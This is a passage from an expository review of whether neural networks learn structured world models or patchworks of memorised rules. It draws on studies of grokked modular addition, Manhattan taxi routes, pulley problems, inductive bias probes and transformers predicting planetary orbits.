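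On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 10 and 5 lies at 225 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, close to the rim. Both are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair whose sum is 3 on the clock. Each answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the line the midpoint is on, or the slice of the pizza that contains it, unless the midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross.

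The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 4 and 10 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Modulo 59 there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites give weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, a pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with six. A clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

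A single pizza circle therefore works for some pairs of numbers and fails for others, as part of a patchwork might. But it applies one rule to every pair, and the distance between the two numbers predicts where it will fail. The separate circles resemble the three copies of the carry rule, except that each circle fails for different pairs.

Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by increasing the strength of attention. They suspect that some networks in between are hybrids, in which some circles use one algorithm and some use the other. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that solved every unseen sum, only about a third of the one-layer ones and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones had clearly circular representations. They left the mechanisms of the others for later study, so perfect accuracy alone does not show that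 those networks are structured in the same way as the circular ones.

More recently, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks of the clock and pizza designs and found almost identical patterns in their hidden units. They conclude that both designs use the same algorithm, and that the pure clock does not occur naturally. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and treat the known solutions as versions of one strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the network picks the candidate that the groups share.

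The number of algorithms depends partly on how much detail one includes, just as Salmon could count Newton's law of gravitation as one law or three. The dispute matters less for distinguishing a patchwork from a structured model, because on either side's account the circular networks use the same few parts to compute every sum.

### Both kinds in one network

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, produced a network that was clearly both patchwork and structured. They trained small networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, a network learned nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and still got nearly all the unseen sums right.

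The network used separate hidden units to apply the rule for sums and to memorise the false answers that broke it. Doshi and colleagues scored each hidden unit by how closely its weights followed a regular wave, and the scores fell into two groups. Removing the least wave-like units first destroyed the memorised false answers but left accuracy on unseen sums high. Removing the most wave-like units first did the reverse. With enough weight decay, the network stopped memorising the false answers and gave the true ones even to training sums with false labels.

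These results are evidence against a sharp line between patchwork and structured models. The two extremes are easy to tell apart in modular addition, since a network early in training depends on memorised answers and a fully grokked one depends on a few frequencies. But a network can move gradually from one to the other, stop partway, go back, or keep both mechanisms. Only its accuracy on unseen sums changes abruptly, when one mechanism starts to outweigh the other.

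### Many small jumps

Large models usually improve smoothly as they grow or train for longer. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that this smooth improvement is made up of many sudden gains. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, in order of how often each is useful. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then the avoidable loss left after n skills is proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about a quarter of that loss.

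They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits from a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. Performance on each subtask stayed flat and then improved suddenly, but the jumps came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

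The evidence from language models is more tentative. Michaud and colleagues followed individual predictions across models of increasing size. Some predictions improved abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes, which fits the hypothesis only if each of those predictions draws on several quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found in practice often don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

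Other researchers keep the idea of separate skills but propose different explanations of how networks acquire them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, and proposes a "domino" model that seems to match published results better. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, which would make most of the learning less sudden. In the experiments in *In-Context Algebra* (2025), a model gained its early skills in distinct jumps and later ones more gradually.

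Language models also show signs of hidden jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likens its findings to grokking. The likeness is suggestive, but as the case of linear regression shows, a jump in a curve is much weaker evidence than the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues recovered.

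Even if the quanta hypothesis is right, large models need not be patchworks at every level. In the artificial task, a network that has learned a subtask can handle any string of 100 digits, far more strings than it could have stored. It is structured within each subtask but a patchwork across the 500, because the subtasks have nothing in common. In language, many skills plausibly build on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that the hypothesis typically treats skills as independent additions and leaves those dependencies largely unexplored. Counting quanta therefore doesn't show how connected a model is.

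## Can behaviour on changed or unfamiliar inputs tell them apart?

Researchers examined the weights and activations of the modular addition networks and worked out how the networks compute their answers. With most systems, an outsider can only change the input and look at the output. People use the term "robustness tests" for several kinds of change, but a structured model should not respond to them all in the same way.

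Suppose a machine has answered 27 + 35 correctly. We can reword the question as "twenty-seven plus thirty-five", change it to 27 + 36, or ask for 127 + 235, which lies outside the range of the original sums but obeys the same rule. A structured model of addition should still answer 62 to the reworded question, 63 to the second sum, and 362 to the longer one, as long as it has room for a third column.

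The table of 10,000 sums can also handle rewording and new numbers within the range. It only needs a front end that turns words into digits. So a good score on either test is weak evidence of structure. A bad score is also inconclusive, because the front end may be at fault.

### Different routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more demanding test for any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. The test uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result which implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

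An imaginary town has six corners, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from west to east along the top row and 4, 5 and 6 along the bottom. Every street is one-way and runs east or south. A taxi going from corner 1 to corner 6 has three routes: east-east-south, east-south-east and south-east-east.

East-south and south-east both bring the taxi to corner 5, so a model with the right map must allow the same continuation after both, which is one more move east. A model that has memorised only the routes east-east-south and south-east-east allows a move east after south-east, but allows nothing after east-south. Vafa and colleagues call this a failure of compression, because the model treats two sequences of moves that lead to the same corner as if they led to different corners.

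The other half of the test is whether the model tells different positions apart. After a single move south, the taxi is at corner 4. East is the only legal move there, as it is at corner 5, but the taxi can go east twice from corner 4 and only once from corner 5. A model with the rule "after going south, keep going east" gets the next move right at both corners without distinguishing between them, so its mistake shows up only in continuations of at least two moves.

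Checking one move at a time can therefore make a model look better than it is. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping disks until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Even the full test has a blind spot, though. A stored list of all three routes through the six-corner town would pass both halves.

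### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried the test on transformers they had trained to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million rides along shortest paths. A second learned from 31 million rides along paths that were shortest after the street lengths were changed slightly to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks.

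All three networks did very well by ordinary standards. Their next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of points were valid. For the first network, 97% of the routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then scored compression and distinction from 0 to 1, where the true map scores 1. Distinction has two scores. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the model makes. They also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn, with a fixed probability at each step, by another legal turn picked at random.

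| Training rides | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid rides without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours | With 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Quanta Magazine describes this as blocking 1% of the streets, but the streets stayed open. The 1% was the chance of an overruled turn.

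Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's rides. It had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to rides from the true map, the map reconstructed from them looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the street map.

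Language models scored low on the same test when it used a logic puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

### A good map and a lost driver

Later work has changed how to read the taxi result. Vafa and colleagues trained on their rides only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same random walks six times, because performance had not levelled off after one pass. With ordinary training, their network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of rides with 75% random detours. Also training a network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. But a network trained with a third method scored only 0.32 on compression and still completed 87% of the rides with detours,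 so the two measures don't always agree.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the original random-walk network and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations as if the taxi were at a different intersection. The network then made the correct move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes, and in none of them without the edit.

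The network was weak at tracking its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a space with only a few hundred important dimensions, so their signals overlap. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection.

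Training had included almost no rides as long as those in the test. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while the test's start and destination points were a median of 32 moves apart. Forced detours pushed the taxi even further away. The test therefore partly measured how well the model handled unfamiliar distances, as well as whether it had learned the map.

The compression score had the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, the activations after both histories indicated the correct shared corner, yet 94 of the pairs had failed the compression test. When they moved the destination further away without changing the histories, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. When they strengthened the signal for the true position throughout each ride, the score on the original test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

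This may also explain the strange reconstructed map. A driver who knows the city but is wrong about which corner they are at makes errors that fit the streets around a different corner, so random errors imitate that driver poorly.

The correction applies to only one of the three networks. In the two trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 13% and 17% of intersections to the same standard. (An earlier readout by Vafa and colleagues had found the position in over 90% of cases for all three networks, but it averaged over rides, so busy intersections counted for more.) Both shortest-path networks did have an internal compass that pointed towards the destination. It seems that a network with a compass and a poor map can find nearly all the shortest routes in Manhattan, as long as it isn't forced to take a wrong turn.

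The forced detours therefore ranked the three networks correctly, but were less reliable as an absolute test because even the best network failed many rides.

### Rewording the question

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no known set of states, so nobody can apply the taxi test to them directly. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, instead used questions with numerical answers, such as how many 10-foot trucks someone needs to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They made 50 paraphrases of each of 15 questions by translating the English through two other languages and back. They then asked each paraphrase with three different values and collected 50 answers to each version, for a total of 7,500 answers per question from each model.

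They then split the variance of the answers exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance between purposes + variance between wordings + variance between repeated answers

A purpose here means one version of the question, such as the one with 500 boxes. The second term is the average variance among wordings with the same purpose, and the third is the average variance among repeated answers to the same prompt. A structured model should have a large first term and a small second one.

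On the truck question, the number of boxes accounted for 80.5% of the variance in the answers of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and wording accounted for 2.3%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 2.4% and 4.8%, so neither had much effect on its answers. Stability under rewording means little by itself, since a system that gave the same answer to every question would also be perfectly stable.

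The shares of variance also depend on the values the experimenters choose. When they asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model how long a trip to Sydney would take from various cities, wording accounted for 38% of the variance and the city for 1%. The 38% is a bad sign, although some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly. The city's 1% could be right if the cities are about equally far from Sydney.

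Kunievsky and Evans deliberately measure consistency rather than correctness, so a model with consistently outdated facts can score well, and so would a complete table of wrong sums. Their method can detect a model that reacts to the wrong features of a question, but it can't distinguish a rule from a list of stored answers.

### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested whether language models use the rule for the mechanical advantage of a pulley system, which is the factor by which the system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. They gave the models 810 diagrams as drawing code and asked about the mechanical advantage, whose true value was between 1 and 5. Some diagrams had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope, so that the number of pulleys did not reveal the answer.

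The four models, from 2023 and 2024, were right between 23% and 26% of the time, compared with 20% for random guesses from 1 to 5. Rope thickness and ceiling height, which are irrelevant, had no detectable effect on their answers. The number of pulleys was the best predictor of their answers, so they seem to have used the heuristic that more pulleys give more mechanical advantage.

In a second experiment, the models had to choose between a working system and a random jumble of the same parts. They picked the working one 81% of the time. GPT-4 explained one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three.

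The third experiment replaced the jumble with a system that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The average score of the two models still available fell to 51%, about chance. GPT-4o scored slightly better than chance, at 55%. But a model that understood a pair of systems should tend to answer correctly whichever system is on the left, and Robertson and Wolff found no sign of this.

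Some irrelevant changes left the models' answers the same, and some relevant ones altered them. But the models failed when the number of pulleys was the same and only the connections mattered. This is good evidence that they did not work out how force travels through the ropes. It is weaker evidence that they are patchworks, because counting pulleys, like sorting photographs by their background, is a single wrong rule.

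### Distractions and impossible questions

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues rebuilt 100 grade-school mathematics problems from templates and found that adding one clause that seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), Golsefid changed the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at five levels. The changes included paraphrases, spelling errors, irrelevant sentences, padding and contradictory instructions. Golsefid then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the 4,473 questions that passed automatic checks.

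Models varied a great deal in how easily they were distracted. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the original problems and 97% of those with irrelevant sentences, in a score that gives more weight to heavier changes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was not distracted either, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. With only 100 underlying problems, chance alone can easily move an accuracy of 90% by three points in either direction, so small differences here mean little, but GPT-4o-mini's drop of 21 points is much larger than that.

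One of Golsefid's seven changes should alter the answer, because it makes the question unanswerable and the right response is to say so. When a necessary number was missing, all four models did this more than 90% of the time. When the question contained an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed out the problem only 7% or 8% of the time. Otherwise they typically worked through the arithmetic and gave a number.

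The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, though the models still objected to missing information. The result suggests that a model can reliably handle the arithmetic of a problem without checking whether the situation makes sense. A single "robustness" score would average these two abilities together. The models' overall accuracy drops sharply at the highest of Golsefid's five levels, mainly because that level contains the impossible premises.

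### A new coat of paint

If structure guaranteed good behaviour on changed inputs, systems designed around a world model should do well on them. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested several such systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. In these systems, an encoder turns each image into a compact description, and a predictor estimates how an action will change it. A planner then tries out actions on the predictor before taking them, much as Craik imagined, and uses the same predictor for every plan.

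One of these systems, LeWorldModel, succeeded 94% of the time in situations like those in training. In a separate series of tests, its success rate was 51% before any visual change. Recolouring the background lowered it to 6%, and recolouring the agent lowered it to 12%. Neither change affects how the block moves, so both are the visual equivalent of rewording a question. Changing the block's shape, which does affect how it moves, also lowered the success rate to 12%.

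Another system, DINO-WM, uses an encoder already trained on other images. Its success rate in the same series started at only 20%. Recolouring the agent or the block made almost no difference, but recolouring the background halved the rate.

We cannot tell from these scores whether the encoder or the predictor failed on the new scene. Every plan depends on both, so a fault in either can ruin all the plans at once, just as disabling the carry step in addition can spoil many sums. A highly structured system could therefore still do poorly when colours change.

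### Theorems without stored proofs

All these tests modify familiar tasks, so a system's training data might have included something similar if it was broad enough. New mathematics problems largely avoid this. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems from their unpublished work. They had already solved the problems, but no solutions had appeared on the internet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist said that at least five were probably right.

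The results of August 2026 are stronger, because the problems had no known solutions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents proofs by an internal version of its Astra model in fields including group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography. Each problem had been open for at least ten years. The model also translated its arguments into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Quartz (2026) reports that the checked versions have no gaps.

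A store of old solutions can't explain these proofs. Even if the model holds thousands of separate techniques and tries combinations until one works, a technique that helps in many different proofs is a reused part, which counts as structure. Blind search also seems unlikely. OpenAI puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which would not pay for much random search through possible proofs.

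Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. That number matters a lot for judging the model's reliability but less for this question, because ten new proofs need an explanation even if the model failed on a thousand other problems.

We can't generalise from these proofs to everything else the model does. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempted proofs because a computer can check each one against a definite standard, which advice on a business plan lacks. A system could therefore have a well-connected model of algebra and a patchwork of rules for business.

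The proofs also don't contradict the pulley results, because the models that failed to follow the ropes were about two years older than the one that proved the theorems.

### Wide training and wrong assumptions

Inputs from outside the training range are the most informative of the three kinds, but the tester has to know what that range was. If the builder extends the adding table to three digits, the table will answer 127 + 235 correctly and look as though it has learned to carry. Developers train language models on so much text that outsiders can rarely be sure what is new to a model. Robertson and Wolff chose drawing code because they thought models were unlikely to have seen pulley problems in that form, but they concede they can't rule it out.

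Wide training can also produce a real model, as it seems to have done with the random walks. So when a widely trained system does well, its success could come from broad coverage or from a general rule.

A structured model can also do worse than a patchwork when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Suppose someone uses the carrying machine to add times, entering 1:45 as 145 and 0:30 as 30. It prints 175, but the right answer is 2:15. The machine carries at ten in every column, but minutes carry into hours at 60. It will therefore fail whenever the minutes add up to 60 or more, which happens for 49% of all pairs of minute values. A short list of memorised sums, taken from a bus timetable, would still give the right answer for every sum on the list.

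Someone who compared only the scores on those entries would prefer the list, even though the carrying machine's wrong answers are all too small by exactly 40.

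## Does the way a system learns a new task show which it is?

The carrying machine would add every pair of clock times correctly with one change, making its tens-of-minutes column carry at six instead of ten. A few examples, such as 1:45 + 0:30 = 2:15, could be enough to show which column to change. The table would have to learn each pair of times separately.

This suggests testing a system by teaching it something new from a small sample, then looking at its answers outside that sample. Those answers depend on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed this test into a procedure called an inductive bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Unlike the taxi study, which evaluated a finished network, this test examines how a network learns.

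By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method guesses better than any other on new cases when results are averaged over every rule that could have produced the data. A method that does well under some rules must therefore do badly under others, so its guesses show which rules it favours.

### A hundred small lessons

The tester first has to choose a world model to test for. In the simplest example, an agent moves along a line with five positions. Each input is a list of moves (left, right or stay) starting from position 1, and the state is the agent's final position. Vafa and colleagues give each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for other inputs. They do this 100 times with new labels, starting from the same trained network each time.

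They don't mark the guesses right or wrong, because the sample may leave more than one answer open. They only check whether the guesses depend on the state, using two scores:

R-IB = the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same guess

D-IB = 1 − the probability that two inputs with different states get the same guess

The inputs "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2, and "right, right" and "right, right, stay" end at position 3. The table gives made-up guesses for these four inputs, in that order, by three learners after four rounds of fine-tuning.

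| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by legal moves | Learner that goes by number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Same position, same guess | 100% | 100% | 50% |
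| Different position, different guess | 50% | 0% | 37.5% |

The second learner can't tell positions 2 and 3 apart, because all three moves are legal at both. The third treats "right, stay" and "right, right" alike, because both sequences are two moves long.

The random labels for positions 2 and 3 match half the time, so even the perfect learner gives the two positions different guesses only half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. On that scale, the first learner scores 1 on both, the second gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and the third gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 0.75.

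Neither score means much alone. A network that guesses at random has an R-IB near 0 but a D-IB near 1, because its guesses for different states differ as often as a perfect learner's do.

### Good orbits, bad forces

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned only to predict planets' positions would also infer the law behind their orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

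They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. To turn positions into tokens, the separate symbols that a transformer reads, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters trained on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

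For the probe, the state consisted of the masses and the relative positions and velocities, and the output to predict in each of the 100 small datasets was a different weighted sum of these. The guesses were now numbers, so Vafa and colleagues measured how far apart the guesses for two inputs were, and compared this distance with that of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network did poorly, often giving similar guesses for very different states and different guesses for similar ones.

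Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the forces in our own solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They took five samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each. This produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. When they ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

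They conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test points, so all five formulas approximate the same fixed function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can easily return a different poor fit for each sample. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it contained a patchwork of laws.

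The oracle in the force experiment passed even though it was a look-up table that filled gaps by averaging. It stored the training examples and predicted each new force from the two most similar states. A table with one entry per state would also score perfectly on R-IB and D-IB. The probe therefore tests whether a learner bases its guesses on the right state, and a patchwork can do that if something else supplies the state.

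Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with another network trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses and tested with an easier version of the probe. They also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), giving them 450 positions from each of five systems and the true force at ten positions per system. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

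### Othello and the legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on the five-position line and on Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip each other's. They compared five network designs: a transformer, which can look back at the whole sequence, and four others that read it one step at a time and update a running memory. In each case they fine-tuned one network that had already learned to predict moves and one that started from random weights. The table gives the score from random weights first, then the score after learning to predict moves.

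| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

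On the line, learning to predict moves raised every network's R-IB, but the transformer's rose the least and ended lowest. Scores fell as the line grew from two positions to five.

After training on 20 million Othello games, the transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet its R-IB was 0.703, against 0.708 for the untrained transformer, and its D-IB was lower. This may be partly because the test inputs all came from different orders of the same ten opening moves. A network that responds mainly to which moves have occurred, regardless of their order, could get a fair R-IB without tracking any discs.

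Other results in the same paper suggest that the transformer had learned a good deal about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict whether black or white had more discs. The network that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, and it also did better on two other questions about the board.

Both results can be true because the tasks use different labels. When every board has a random label, the learner can't use one board's label to predict a similar board's, so the task tests only whether it treats two move sequences that lead to exactly the same board alike. A network that represents every square, but also the order of the moves, could do badly on this test and still be good at counting discs.

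Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores learn such tasks better. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions, without giving the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes but with a minus sign, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, because its nearly random guesses gave it a D-IB of 0.99, but it came last or almost last on all three questions. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8.

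The networks seem to have been responding to which next moves were legal rather than to the board itself. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal next moves with pairs that had different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, and every network showed a gap in the same direction, both on the line and in Othello. When networks were fine-tuned to reproduce the board, they often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

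Grouping boards by their legal moves is a coarse version of the true state, and a learner can apply it to every board, so it isn't a patchwork. The networks must also have learned more than this grouping, because they hardly ever chose an illegal move, and two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones a turn later. These networks may have contained more than fine-tuning revealed, since other researchers have found the board encoded inside networks trained on Othello.

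### A planet in 7,000 pieces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the orbit network lacked a good map of space, which was a more basic problem than its missing law. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random, so the embeddings of neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those of distant bins. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

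Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released, looking for a direction in its embeddings that matched the true coordinate. The best one had an R² of about 0.86. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (one is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the typical error is about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The network predicted positions well, so it must have encoded the finer detail less directly. But a rule about distance is hard to learn from a few examples if distance itself is hard to compute.

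The map improves with more training data and gets worse with more bins. In experiments with simple waves, the map's shortfall, 1 − R², was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. The network builds a long orbit by feeding its own predictions back in, so small errors grow, and many of the simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, it did better than the best network with bins at every amount of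 data they tried.

### Two models of the same orbit

The improved network learned different things depending on its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues fitted linear readouts (weighted sums of activations) for quantities describing the force and for quantities describing the ellipse, which were its length, width, and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is.

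With 100 past positions, the readouts recovered the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Context lengths in between gave intermediate results.

Two positions are enough because Newton's laws need only the planet's position and velocity. For a short time step Δt,

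next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles the Sun at a distance of 1, where gravity also has strength 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves it 0.2² = 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. A network with 100 past positions can work out which ellipse the planet is on and continue along it without this calculation.

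A small change in what a model is shown can matter more than the model's size. In Guo and Liu's *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), transformers had to continue patterns on a grid whose cells change according to a fixed local rule. When a small transformer was shown each cell's earlier neighbourhood, its share of perfect continuations under unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%.

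The force-based network predicted orbits less accurately than the ellipse model. Longer contexts gave lower errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse model being more robust to noise and so better at predicting far into the future. The force-based network has to estimate the planet's velocity from two positions. If each is off by 0.001, the step between them can be off by 0.002, and over 50 steps this alone can add up to an error of 0.1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise.

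So a test of robustness to noise would rank Kepler above Newton, even though Newton's law applies far more widely. The comparison is a little unfair to Newton, because shortening the context also removed 98 of the 100 observations. An astronomer using Newton's law would fit it to the whole record. Liu and colleagues report no network that combined a precise force with a long context, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the ellipse and how much from the extra data.

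### Is ellipse-fitting a patchwork?

Liu and colleagues call the ellipse model curve-fitting and liken it to memorising the training data. In his blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu treats it as a valid world model, arguing that world models are not unique. The blog post's view seems closer to the truth, because the network uses the same few quantities for every orbit, including new ones, rather than storing a list of orbits. That makes it a structured model of single planets orbiting a star.

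Kepler's model of planetary orbits would be only one piece of a patchwork if the domain were all of mechanics, since pendulums and colliding balls would each need another rule. Vafa draws the same line in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, where he says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to new ones.

More data of the same kind can't show which model a network has. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows with distance. If both have strength 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there at speed 1 moves in the same circle under either law, so even a perfect, endless recording of it could not be used to distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 does distinguish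 them, because it accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force.

For one planet and a fixed star, a model based on ellipses and one based on forces also predict the same path. Their predictions would differ for three bodies of similar size, whose orbits are generally not ellipses. Ziming Liu expects that training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, would favour a force-based network. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based network could handle cases far outside its training, but they did not test this.

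### Missing, or only unused?

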